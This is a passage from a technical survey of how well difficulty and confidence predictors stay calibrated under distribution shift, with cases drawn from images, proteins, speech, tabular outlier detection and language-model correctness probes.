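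The number of samples needed grows very quickly, and the theorem can't explain all of the results. In one experiment, 10% of the training images and 90% of the test images were corrupted. Each random sample contained 20 images. The chance that 18 or more of them would be corrupted is less than one in a quadrillion, yet VIDS was more accurate than the three methods it was compared with. Something else must explain that accuracy, perhaps the prior itself.

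The evidence on calibration is limited. Slavutsky and Blei report calibration error only for an artificial task with one input, where the training data lacked the middle of the range. VIDS had an error of 0.011, compared with 0.018 to 0.099 for the other methods. The true curve continued smoothly through the gap, which made extrapolation easier. For real data, they report accuracy on images and the size of the errors on regression tasks.

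### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control turns an uncertainty score, which can come from a difficulty predictor or the model's own confidence, into a rule for abstaining with a guaranteed limit on the error rate. The method tests a range of thresholds on a labeled calibration set. For each threshold, it counts the mistakes among the answered questions and computes an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. It then uses the most permissive threshold whose bound is below the target.

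The guarantee requires new questions to come from the same distribution as the calibration set. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when they don't, using Qwen3-4B, multiple-choice science questions from ARC Challenge, and a target error rate of 0.10. The uncertainty score was the model's confidence in its chosen answer.

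They set the threshold on easy questions and applied it to hard ones, using another model's scores to decide which questions were hard. The error rate among the answered questions was 0.233, more than twice the target. The same confidence level came with many more mistakes on hard questions than on easy ones, so the score was group-blind, like the predictor that outputs 0.21 for both day and night.

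When Salem and colleagues instead defined "hard" by Qwen's own confidence, the system answered no hard questions and had no errors. This follows from the definition, which makes every hard question a low-confidence one. They recognize this and treat the other version as the proper test. With a threshold set on hard questions, the system rejected every easy question, although the model could have answered them all with an error rate of 0.8%.

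Under a milder shift, in which the share of hard questions rose from a third to a half, Qwen's error rate still exceeded the target in 31% of trials. Another model again decided which questions were hard. Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions reduced the 31% to 2%, but much of the benefit probably came from answering fewer questions. A single stricter threshold protected the worst group about as well as a more elaborate version with a hierarchy of groups when both answered the same number of questions.

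Salem and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict whether Qwen's answer was right. Without any shift, Qwen answered only 5% of questions when conformal risk control used the probe's scores, compared with 85% when it used the model's own confidence. The probe must have ranked too many wrong answers among those it scored as safest. Salem and colleagues attribute the result to poor calibration, but rescaling the scores would not change which questions are answered, because the method chooses its threshold from their order.

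### Recalibration on new labels

Labels from the new cameras help with every kind of shift, including changes in the correct answers, because they measure the new error rate directly. Suppose a difficulty predictor's average output is 0.2 and the base model mislabels 20 of 50 newly checked photographs. The estimated error rate is 0.4, twice the average output, so one would double every output. The standard error of that factor of 2 is about 0.35 with 50 labels and half that with 200.

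Multiplying every output by a single factor can fully correct a predictor only if its estimates are all off by the same proportion. In the last row of the earlier table, the true average loss is 0.346, but the group-aware predictor estimates 0.274. Multiplying its outputs by 1.26 corrects the average and brings the night estimate to 0.366, close to the true 0.37. But it also raises the day estimate, which was correct, from 0.13 to 0.164. Fitting a separate factor for each group would solve this, but requires enough labels in each group.

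Conformal methods need a minimum number of labeled examples to guarantee a given error rate. If a system makes no mistakes on n answered questions, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which first drops below 0.10 at n = 29. The results of Salem and colleagues are consistent with this. They moved Llama-3.1-8B from MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions, to ARC Challenge and set a new threshold using only ARC labels.

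| New labels | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0% |
| 50 | 28% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 250 | 68% |
| 500 | 70% |

With a large ARC calibration set and no shift, the share was also about 70%. The old MMLU-Pro threshold, used without new labels, gave a share of 29%. Reweighting the old questions by an estimate of w raised this to 38%, so using only 100 new labels was already better than using the old data.

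Even a change in the prompt can require new labels. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen to reason step by step, the old threshold gave an error rate of 20.3%. A new threshold lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%.

New labels can't make up for a weak model or a weak confidence score. In a move between two trivia datasets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the system answered no questions, even with 500 new labels. Probably no threshold could meet the target, because the model made too many mistakes on TriviaQA or its confidence didn't separate those mistakes well enough from correct answers. Salem and colleagues instead conclude that thresholds don't transfer between such datasets, but that doesn't explain why a threshold set only from the new labels also failed.

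## Tests under shift with images, proteins and speech

No difficulty predictor can stay calibrated under every shift, so the only way to learn which shifts a predictor can handle is to test it. The design of the test can substantially change the result.

### What a fair test requires

For an ecologist with new cameras, a fair test of a difficulty predictor would follow five rules:

1. Freeze the base model and the difficulty predictor before the new photographs arrive.
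2. Use labels from the new cameras only for scoring, never for training, choosing settings or setting a threshold.
3. Score the base model's own confidence on the same photographs.
4. Report calibration and ranking separately.
5. Allow for the fall in the base model's accuracy.

A method can look much better than it is when it is tuned on the same kind of shifted data used to test it. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 uncertainty methods on ImageNet. One was a Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's activations lie from those of the training classes. It learned its layer weights from images with the same corruptions, at the same strength, as those in the main test. In that test, it was the best method at telling corrupted images from clean ones. Ensembles overtook it one corruption level higher, and at the two highest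 levels it did worse than an ordinary classifier's own confidence.

If the difficulty predictor used labels from the old cameras, the classifier's own confidence should be adjusted with those labels too before the two are compared. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2022) tested 484 ImageNet classifiers in *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?*, which they have since split into two updated papers. They found that temperature scaling, which fits one number to held-out labels, usually improved the classifiers' AUROC for errors as well as their calibration. Temperature scaling can change how photographs rank by confidence because it acts on the scores (logits) of all the classes. Suppose two photographs both have a largest probability of 0.6. In the first, one other species has the remaining 0.4, and in the second, four species share it equally. Dividing all the scores by 2 lowers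 the largest probability to 0.55 in the first and 0.38 in the second. A difficulty predictor that beats the raw probabilities but not the rescaled ones adds little.

Galil and colleagues illustrate the need for separate scores with two imaginary models that predict share prices. Model A is right 95% of the time, and its confidence is always 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. The table gives their scores. AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average error rate over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

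| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 40% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.40 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| AURC | 0.05 | 0.23 |

An investor who acted only on model B's confident predictions would never be wrong, but model A scores better on both ECE and AURC. Similarly, among real classifiers, EfficientNet-V2-XL had better accuracy and AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, but no threshold on its confidence could guarantee accuracy above 95%. ViT-B/32-SAM was more than 95% accurate whenever it classified fewer than half of the images.

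AURC depends heavily on accuracy, so it gets worse under shift even if the ranking is as good as before. The ecologist can still use it to compare two scores for the same frozen model on the same photographs. To compare how well a score works on old and new photographs, the ecologist would need AUROC or another measure that allows for the change in accuracy.

### Early tests on corrupted images

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under shift. It tested plain softmax probabilities, temperature scaling, ensembles of ten networks and several approximate Bayesian methods on images, text and advertising data. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests used 16 kinds of image distortion, each at five intensities.

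Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortions grew stronger. Temperature scaling gave a low expected calibration error under mild distortion, but the error rose significantly as the distortion increased. Ensembles were the best calibrated under strong distortion. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help under medium or strong distortion, so the ensembles' advantage came from more than their size. An ensemble of five networks provided most of the benefit.

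The results on handwritten digits show that a test on familiar data can be misleading. One Bayesian method had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits, but it had the best Brier score by a wide margin when the researchers rotated or moved the digits a long way. Under shift, temperature scaling had a worse Brier score than nearly every other method except the plain probabilities.

Ovadia and colleagues did not test a learned difficulty predictor. The most similar method they tested is temperature scaling, which also learns from held-out labeled data but fits only one number. A difficulty predictor fits thousands of weights to the same kind of data, so it is more likely to learn patterns that hold only in that data. But it might also learn that blurred images are hard, which a single temperature can't represent.

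### Loss-prediction heads on ImageNet

Mucsányi and colleagues included two difficulty predictors in their benchmark. Both are heads on the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 classifier, trained at the same time as the classifier. The loss head uses squared error to learn to predict the log loss, and the correctness head uses cross-entropy to learn the probability that the predicted label is right.

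On ordinary ImageNet images, most methods had an AUROC for detecting errors within 0.014 of an ordinary classifier's. The exceptions the paper names are the Mahalanobis detector, which was much worse, and two "evidential" networks, which were considerably better. Evidential networks output an amount of evidence for each class, so they can indicate a lack of evidence for every class. These networks were less accurate classifiers, and they lost their advantage in a comparison at similar accuracy. Neither difficulty head's AUROC differed much from that of the plain probabilities.

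This is not a strong test of the held-out recipe. Mucsányi and colleagues list the methods that needed separate validation data for training, and the two difficulty heads are not among them. The heads therefore learned from the classifier's performance on its own training images, where it makes unusually few mistakes. A head trained on held-out images might have done better.

#### Stable ranking as accuracy falls

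Mucsányi and colleagues then used ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet test images with many kinds of damage at five levels of severity. Classification accuracy fell from about 78% on clean images to below 25% at the highest level. But the AUROC for detecting errors stayed almost constant for every method except the Mahalanobis detector.

This is encouraging for ranking, but it doesn't settle whether the predictions are calibrated. Suppose a difficulty predictor divides clean images into an easy half and a hard half and predicts the right error rate for each. If heavy blur then adds 0.6 to both error rates and the predictions stay the same, the predictor still ranks the two halves correctly but underestimates both error rates by 0.6.

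| | Clean images | Blurred images |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted error rate (easy, hard) | 0.05, 0.35 | 0.05, 0.35 |
| True error rate (easy, hard) | 0.05, 0.35 | 0.65, 0.95 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 20% |
| AUROC | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.60 |

The AUROC stays the same because it compares blurred images only with other blurred images. If the images that were hardest before blurring are still the hardest afterward, the AUROC should not fall. A test on a mix of clean and blurred images would be more demanding, because the predictor would also have to score the blurred ones as harder.

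The paper suggests that the stability may also arise because ImageNet covers so many natural images that damaged ones are less unfamiliar to the network. Each level of ImageNet-C also mixes mild and serious kinds of damage, so a score that responds to severity can rank images partly by how damaged they are. But this mixing can't be the whole explanation, because on a damaged version of CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by a similar amount and the AUROC fell too.

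The paper gives less evidence on calibration. For damaged images, it reports ECE only at the mildest level of damage, where ECE hardly changed on ImageNet but got clearly worse for some methods on CIFAR-10. Two methods became better calibrated on the damaged ImageNet images. This can happen if a model is underconfident on clean images, because its accuracy then falls closer to its confidence.

Mucsányi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence at the higher levels. They also scored the predicted chance of error with a log score, which depends on both calibration and ranking, and on ImageNet the score stayed roughly constant across all levels. In the example above, the average log loss would have risen from 0.42 to 1.49, so a failure that severe is unlikely. But Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration on ImageNet got worse as the same family of distortions became stronger. The difference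 may come from how the two groups trained their networks, but a constant AUROC can't show whether it does.

Results from CIFAR-10 are also a poor guide to ImageNet. For nine of the benchmark's thirteen tasks, the methods' rankings on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.5 or less. In one task, the uncertainty estimates had to match how much human annotators disagreed about each image. The loss head was among the best methods for this on CIFAR-10 but did worse than the ordinary classifier on ImageNet. Lahlou and colleagues showed DEUP's success on images with CIFAR-10, so it needs testing on a larger dataset.

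### Learned confidence and plain probabilities

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2023) introduced FD-Shifts, a benchmark with a wider range of shifts. It includes damaged images, new varieties of known classes, entirely new classes, and the camera-trap photographs from *WILDS*. The methods tested included ConfidNet and the confidence branch of DeVries and Taylor. The classifier's largest softmax probability performed best overall.

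The benchmark's main measure is AURC. This is reasonable for choosing a complete system, because users care about how many errors go undetected. But when a method retrains the classifier, a poor AURC may reflect a less accurate classifier rather than a worse confidence score. ConfidNet leaves the classifier unchanged, so that explanation doesn't apply to it. Its modest gains on familiar images evidently don't carry over reliably to unfamiliar ones.

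Overfitting can also spoil a difficulty predictor before any shift occurs. In *Scene Uncertainty and the Wellington Posterior of Deterministic Image Classifiers*, Tsuei, Golatkar and Soatto (2021) studied how a classifier's label changes between images of the same scene. "Wellington Posterior" is their name for the distribution of labels the classifier would give to other images the scene could have produced. They ran a classifier on 20 frames around a moment in a video and measured the entropy of the 20 labels. They then trained small networks to predict this entropy from the classifier's response to the middle frame alone.

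The table gives the squared error of these networks on ImageNetVid, a set of videos with 30 classes.

| Input to the small network | Training error | Validation error |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | 0.0086 | 0.0123 |
| Class scores before softmax | 0.0047 | 0.0189 |
| Activations of a late layer | 0.0030 | 0.0200 |

The late layer contains the most information. The network that used it had the lowest error on the training videos but the highest on the validation videos, because more inputs gave it more ways to memorize the training data.

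On the test videos, the network that used class probabilities had an average absolute error of 0.059, against 0.115 for an estimate taken directly from those probabilities. Most scenes had almost no variation, so always answering zero would have done nearly as well, with an error of about 0.063 (if the paper's entropies use natural logarithms). On Objectron, an easier set of videos, none of the small networks beat the direct estimate.

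Tsuei and colleagues conclude that a single output of the classifier doesn't contain the information needed to predict this variation. The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, since some estimates correlated at about 0.7 with the measured entropy. Entropy also differs from difficulty, because it is zero when a classifier gives the same wrong label to all 20 frames. The study is therefore mainly a warning about overfitting.

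### Depth, age and image enlargement

Difficulty predictors for numerical outputs have had more varied tests. Yu and colleagues attached networks to frozen models that estimate the distance to each point in a street scene, predict a person's age from a photograph, or enlarge a small image.

Most of these networks learn a scale for the error at each input. One version assumes that errors follow a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak and long tails. Its loss is

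log(2b) + |error| / b

where b is the network's output. The average of this loss is lowest when b equals the average absolute error, so the network estimates expected loss in the sense used for other difficulty predictors. The Gaussian version works in the same way for squared error.

#### Ranking errors in damaged street scenes

To test how well the predicted errors ranked the pixels, Yu and colleagues removed the pixels with the highest predicted error, 5% at a time, and measured the error of the remaining distances. They compared this with removing pixels at random and removing those with the largest actual errors. Damage to the images increases the errors, so raw scores are hard to compare across levels of damage. To correct for this, the table gives the improvement over random removal as a share of the largest possible improvement, calculated from their figures for root mean square error.

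| Add-on network | Clean images | Damage level 3 | Damage level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 90% | 80% | 65% |
| Gaussian | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| Laplace | 90% | 82% | 72% |
| Generalized Gaussian | 88% | 71% | 38% |

The four networks were almost equally good on clean images, so a test without shift would have given little reason to choose between them. At the highest level of damage, the Laplace network kept most of its advantage over random removal. The generalized Gaussian network, which also learns the shape of the error distribution, lost more than half of its advantage. Ranking was less stable here than on ImageNet, though the tasks and measures differ.

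#### Calibration in image enlargement

For image enlargement, Yu and colleagues measured calibration directly, using a counterpart of ECE for the size of errors. On the Set14 test set, the Laplace network's calibration error rose from 0.0040 on clean images to 0.0461 at the highest level of damage, and the generalized Gaussian network's rose from 0.0137 to 0.0509.

The Laplace network's calibration error was less than a third of the other network's on clean images but only about 9% lower on badly damaged ones, so better calibration on familiar inputs gave almost no protection against shift. Part of the rise in calibration error is expected, because it is measured in the same units as the prediction errors, which also grew.

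#### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

Yu and colleagues' own method, DIDO, sorts the base model's errors into equal groups by size and collects evidence for each group. Its uncertainty is

number of groups / (number of groups + total evidence)

This value is 8/(8 + 72) = 0.1 with eight groups and 72 units of evidence, and 1 with no evidence. A high value means that the training data contained little like this input, regardless of how large the error is likely to be.

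The table gives the AUROC of three methods at separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs. The distance model was trained on outdoor street scenes and the age model on faces.

| Unfamiliar inputs | Laplace network | DIDO | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes (distance) | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| House numbers (age) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Pets (age) | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Artificial noise (age) | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

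The original add-on network for distance had an AUROC of 0.60 on the indoor scenes, which is close to guessing. DIDO separated indoor from outdoor scenes almost perfectly but did little better than chance on pets, perhaps because a pet's face resembles a person's closely enough to count as evidence. The Laplace network did much better on pets. No method was reliable on every test, and the ensemble gave noise a lower uncertainty than faces more often than not.

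These scores also don't measure calibration. No age estimate can be right for a photograph of a house number, so the best response is to reject the image. Indoor scenes have true distances, but the test only measured whether indoor pixels had higher uncertainty than outdoor ones. DIDO could pass it even if its uncertainties didn't show which predicted indoor distances were accurate.

### Confidence heads in widely used systems

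Several popular systems contain a difficulty predictor, although their makers usually call its output a confidence or quality score.

#### AlphaFold

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, gives each amino acid a score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT. The score comes from a head on the network that learned to predict how well the predicted distances between that amino acid and its neighbors would match those in the experimental structure.

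Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly Accurate Protein Structure Prediction with AlphaFold*, tested the score on 10,795 protein chains that had entered the public database after the training data. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.76, and the best-fitting line was

actual accuracy = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

A chain with a score of 90 would therefore have an actual accuracy of about 89 on average. This is among the best evidence that a difficulty predictor can stay calibrated on new inputs. But the shift is mild, since new entries in the database are often similar to old ones.

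Proteins that can fold into two different shapes are a harder case. In *AlphaFold Predictions of Fold-Switched Conformations Are Driven by Structure Memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) generated hundreds of thousands of predictions for such proteins. AlphaFold found both shapes for 35% of the proteins that were probably in its training data and for one of seven that were not. AlphaFold 2's confidence scores tended to be higher for predictions that didn't match the experimentally observed alternative shape than for those that did.

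For these proteins, the ranking itself was wrong, probably because the head learned from comparisons with one recorded structure at a time, so its training never rewarded a high score for a second correct shape. A biologist who kept only the most confident predictions would tend to discard the ones they needed.

#### Segment Anything

Meta's Segment Anything model can propose several outlines for one click, and it predicts how closely each one overlaps the true object. Kirillov, Mintun and colleagues (2023) trained this predictor with squared error in *Segment Anything*. Choosing the best of several outlines only requires the predictions to rank them correctly. But the public code for outlining everything in an image discards outlines with a predicted overlap below 0.88 by default, and a fixed threshold like this works as intended only if the predictions are calibrated.

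Medical images are a severe test because the model learned mostly from ordinary photographs. In *Segment Anything Model for Medical Image Analysis*, Mazurowski, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested it on 19 medical datasets. With a single prompt, the average overlap ranged from 0.11 on MRI scans of the spine to 0.87 on X-rays of the hip. To stay calibrated, the model's predicted quality score would have to fall almost as far as the overlap did. If it averaged 0.8 on the spine scans, it would be too high by about 0.7. Checking its calibration requires comparing the predicted scores with the true overlap separately for each type of scan.

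Medical images pose a further difficulty because a click on a spine could refer to one vertebra, the whole spine or a tumor, and an outline that fits one of these well can be useless for another. The head can detect a clean boundary without information about which structure the doctor wanted.

#### Speech recognition

In speech recognition, a confidence module is usually a small network that estimates whether each word in a transcript is right. It learns from recordings with correct transcripts, using features of the recognizer's output. It scores only the words in that output, so it can't directly flag a word the recognizer left out.

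Learned confidence modules usually estimate confidence better than softmax probabilities do on familiar speech, but they can get much worse when the sound or the subject matter changes. In *Improving Confidence Estimation on Out-of-Domain Data for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a recognizer and its confidence module on audiobooks, then tested both on recorded talks and telephone conversations. They improved calibration and ranking on the new speech by adding a language model for the new domain and by training the module on automatic transcripts of new recordings. Neither method requires new human transcripts, but both require material from the new domain, so the improvements come from adaptation and don't show how a predictor frozen beforehand would perform.

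A larger predictor is another remedy. In *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025) retrained OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper to estimate how likely each word in a transcript is to be correct. The smallest Whisper, about the same size as a strong confidence module, matched it on familiar speech and did better on eight datasets from other domains. A large version beat the module on every dataset. Whisper was originally trained on a very wide variety of recordings, so the eight domains were probably more familiar to it than to the module. This supports using pretrained features in a difficulty predictor, but the benefit may shrink on speech that Whisper's training didn't cover.

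### Agreement with another uncertainty estimate

Some predictors learn to copy a slower uncertainty method instead of learning from errors. *FoMo-X* (Klüttermann, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) adds such a predictor to a model that finds outliers, such as fraudulent payments, in tables of data. The base model trained only on artificial tables, but given normal rows from a new table, it can estimate the probability that another row is an outlier without further training.

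The slower method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the base model ten times on the same row, with a random 10% of the internal activations switched off each time, and uses the standard deviation of the ten predictions as the uncertainty. The head learns to predict, in a single run, the logarithm of that standard deviation.

The uncertainty head works very well as a fast approximation of Monte Carlo dropout, even on data quite unlike its training data. Its rank correlation with Monte Carlo dropout reached almost 0.99 on artificial tables and was at least 0.90 on most of 47 real datasets. The uncertainty head and another head together added less than 2% to the running time.

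But a perfect copy of an uncertainty estimate has all the faults of the original. Suppose the base model gives a fraudulent payment an outlier probability of 0.02 in all ten runs. The standard deviation is zero, so Monte Carlo dropout gives almost no uncertainty, and so does the copy. The correlation between the two estimates would be 1 even if neither separated right answers from wrong ones.

Copying the standard deviation also transfers more easily than predicting errors. The standard deviation depends only on the base model and its input, and the head receives the activations that largely determine it. Whether an answer is right also depends on facts outside the model and its input, and the relation between activations and errors can change from one table to the next.

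Klüttermann and colleagues trained another head to predict the base model's AUROC for finding outliers across a whole dataset. The rank correlation between predicted and actual performance was about 0.95 on artificial data but about −0.01 on the real datasets, so the head had learned nothing useful about real data. A head that predicted the best threshold for calling a row an outlier also did worse on real data, falling from 0.95 to 0.60, and its thresholds were usually too low.

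The comparison with the uncertainty head isn't perfect, because these heads predict one number for a whole dataset. Klüttermann and colleagues think that such properties are harder to learn than properties of single rows. Another of their heads gives some evidence about single rows. It labels each row as surely or likely normal, or surely or likely an outlier, and also learned only from artificial tables. On a real medical dataset, these labels had the following error rates:

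| Label | Rows | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Surely normal | 688 | 0.6% |
| Likely normal | 132 | 15.2% |
| Likely outlier | 177 | 17.5% |
| Surely outlier | 7 | 14.3% |

The distinction between "surely" and "likely" was very useful for normal rows, but seven rows are too few to judge it for outliers. Across the real datasets, the labels were most informative where the base model was already accurate, and less informative where users would most need a warning.

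## Tests under shift in language models

A language model can answer trivia questions, solve equations and write programs, so a difficulty predictor trained on one of these tasks may be used on another. Most studies test these predictors by training them on one set of questions and measuring ranking or calibration on a different set.

### The "I know" head

In an influential early test, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) gave a language model an extra output head that estimates, from the question alone, the probability that the model knows the answer. They sampled many answers to each training question and trained the head on the results, so it learned to output 0.6 for a question that the model got right in 60% of samples.

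On new kinds of task, the head still partly separated the questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. Those probabilities rose when the prompt included a relevant document, or a hint for a mathematics problem. A hint doesn't change a problem's subject, so the head had probably learned more than which subjects are hard.

### Three explanations for poor transfer

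A predictor can do badly on a new task for at least three reasons, which can also combine:

- **Task-specific features:** the activations that separate right from wrong answers on the old task don't do so on the new one. For example, a probe may detect whether the model can recall a fact, which is little help with a long calculation.
- **A changed base rate:** errors are more or less common than before. The predictor still ranks the questions well, but its estimates stay close to the old error rate.
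- **Topic or wording:** the predictor has learned that questions about tennis, or questions with a certain phrase, tend to go wrong. These cues may be missing from the new task or mean something else there.

A change in the base rate of errors is the easiest of these to correct. Suppose the model was wrong on half of the old questions and is wrong on 90% of the new ones, but the questions it gets right look the same as before, and so do the ones it gets wrong. The odds of an error are now nine times as high, so a predicted error rate of 0.2 should become 0.69, and one of 0.5 should become 0.9. This correction doesn't change how the questions rank by predicted error rate, and a few dozen new labels are enough to estimate it.

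The table shows what one would expect from four tests if only one of the explanations applied.

| Test | Task-specific features | Changed base rate | Topic or wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on the new task | Falls | Stays the same | Falls |
| One correction fitted to new labels | Leaves the ranking poor | Restores calibration | Leaves the ranking poor |
| Predictor given only the text or topic, on the old task | Worse than the probe | Not informative | As good as the probe |
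| Ranking within a single topic of the old task | Good | Good | Close to chance |

### Probes that receive only the question

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations at the end of a question, before it began to answer. They then averaged the activations for questions the model got right, and separately for those it got wrong. The difference between the two averages, w, is their "correctness direction". A new question with activations h gets the score

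score = (h − m) · w / |w|

where m is the midpoint between the two averages. The score isn't a probability, so their experiment tests ranking but not calibration.

They found the direction with questions from TriviaQA and tested it on five other datasets. Three ask for facts: the country a city is in, the year a notable person was born, and the country that won a certain Olympic gold medal. The other two are simple arithmetic ("What is 5 plus 2?") and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. For comparison, they trained a predictor on embeddings of the questions from a separate OpenAI model, and also asked each model to state its confidence. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the six models.

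| Test questions | Probe | Text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (same dataset) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On TriviaQA, the text-only predictor was slightly better than the probe, so an evaluation on that dataset alone would have favored it. But the probe was better on average on all the new datasets except GSM8K, and the text-only predictor did worse than chance on simple arithmetic. Much of what a predictor can learn from the text of trivia questions therefore doesn't carry over to other datasets, and the probe relied on it less.

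Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a signal of the model's own competence. The comparison doesn't quite show that, because the outside text model differs from the tested models in many ways. Another language model's activations would be a better control, and *Masked by Consensus* found that a model's own activations had only a small advantage over another model's.

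#### The failure on word problems

The AUROC on GSM8K ranged from 0.50 to 0.60, and the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, had the lowest. A changed base rate can't explain these low scores, since it would have left the ranking intact. Neither can a lack of training data, since about 2,560 trivia questions were enough to match the results of the full training set, and adding more didn't help on GSM8K. Directions found with GSM8K questions ranked other GSM8K questions reasonably well, so the activations contain useful information about these problems. The trivia direction doesn't capture that information, which suggests that the features are task-specific.

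The trivia direction ranked simple arithmetic about as well as cities, so the usual summary of this result, that such probes work for facts and fail for mathematics, is too broad. Word problems differ from both because they need several steps. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also used no special prompts for reasoning, and their models solved only 11% to 44% of the GSM8K problems. Predicting failure may be a different task when a model can work through a problem at length. Lugoloobi and colleagues, whose models did reason, found partial transfer from one mathematical dataset to another.

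#### Signs that the direction tracks familiarity

Some models answered "I don't know" to certain questions although the prompt urged them to answer. These questions had the lowest scores, below those the model answered wrongly. Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had some of the highest scores among the people whose birth years Mistral 7B got right. A. A. Milne, who wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh*, also had a high score, but the model gave 1892 instead of 1882. The direction may therefore mostly represent how familiar a subject is. This would explain why it works across many kinds of factual question, and perhaps why it works for sums with small, common numbers.

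The directions found with the smaller datasets were mostly orthogonal, meaning that a question's score on one is unrelated to its score on another. The directions for cities and birth years were an exception. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues infer that some directions capture cues specific to a dataset rather than correctness. The direction found with TriviaQA transferred best, probably because no single cue works for such a wide range of questions.

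### Detectors that examine the answer

A predictor can also run after the model has answered. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, trained linear classifiers to detect errors from the activations at the exact words of the answer, such as "Paris" in a longer sentence about the capital of France. These classifiers detected errors better than earlier methods. But they transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, such as two kinds of factual recall, and Orgad and colleagues found no universal signal of truthfulness. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports partial transfer, also between tasks that need similar skills, for a method that changes a model's activations to improve its answers.

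#### A paper that changed its conclusion

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) first offered a geometric explanation for this pattern. They took 50 multiple-choice questions from a dataset, attached each possible answer to its question, and averaged the difference between the activations for right and wrong answers. To answer a new question, they chose the option whose activations lay furthest along the direction of this average difference.

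They used science questions from ARC Challenge, exam questions from MMLU, and questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. The directions for the three datasets were nearly orthogonal in most of the five models tested. They concluded that language models have separate internal representations for different kinds of correctness.

The paper's own transfer results cast doubt on the idea that nearly orthogonal directions represent unrelated kinds of correctness. In a small Qwen model, the ARC direction was nearly orthogonal to the direction found with biology questions, yet it improved accuracy on biology questions by 20 percentage points over the model's output probabilities. The biology direction gave no improvement. If the two directions had represented unrelated kinds of correctness, the ARC direction should have been useless for biology.

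A more likely explanation is noise, because only 10 to 30 biology questions were available for finding that direction. Noise makes directions look less alike than they are. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are orthogonal. If two estimates each have a cosine of 0.7 with the same true direction, and their errors are unrelated, the cosine between them will be about 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

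The current version of the paper has a new title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, and a different conclusion. Armstrong and colleagues now find that the directions from knowledge benchmarks agree, and that only the TruthfulQA direction is nearly orthogonal to the others. They also find that their method does worse than the best score based on the model's output in all 36 comparisons on knowledge benchmarks.

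In the first version, the only output-based score was the probability of the answer's text, adjusted for length. It gave the right option for only 35% to 48% of the ARC questions, where guessing gives about 25%, so it was a weak baseline. Comparing a difficulty predictor with a classifier's raw probabilities instead of the rescaled ones has the same problem.

The TruthfulQA result needs some caution too, because many of its correct answers deny a popular belief and a direction could partly identify them by their wording. But *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap* also found that the gap between what models' activations contain and what their answers express appears mainly on tests of reasoning, truthfulness and bias, and is much smaller on tests of knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues found a large gap on factual questions, though these were open-ended and the comparison was between a trained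 probe and untrained output scores.

The first version also included a test on free-form answers. A model wrote five answers to each TriviaQA question, and the ARC direction was used to select one. This gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% for always choosing the best of the five. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the poor result to the change from short answers to full sentences. That is plausible, but the dataset also changed, so the test can't separate the two effects.

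### Capability calibration

The experiments described so far mostly measure ranking or accuracy. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) also measured how far probes' estimates were from a model's true success rate on each question, which they estimated from 100 answers. They call an estimate "capability-calibrated" if it matches the true rate.

Their Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate and this success rate, not between the estimate and the outcome of a single answer. It therefore excludes the randomness of the model's answers, and a perfect estimate scores 0.

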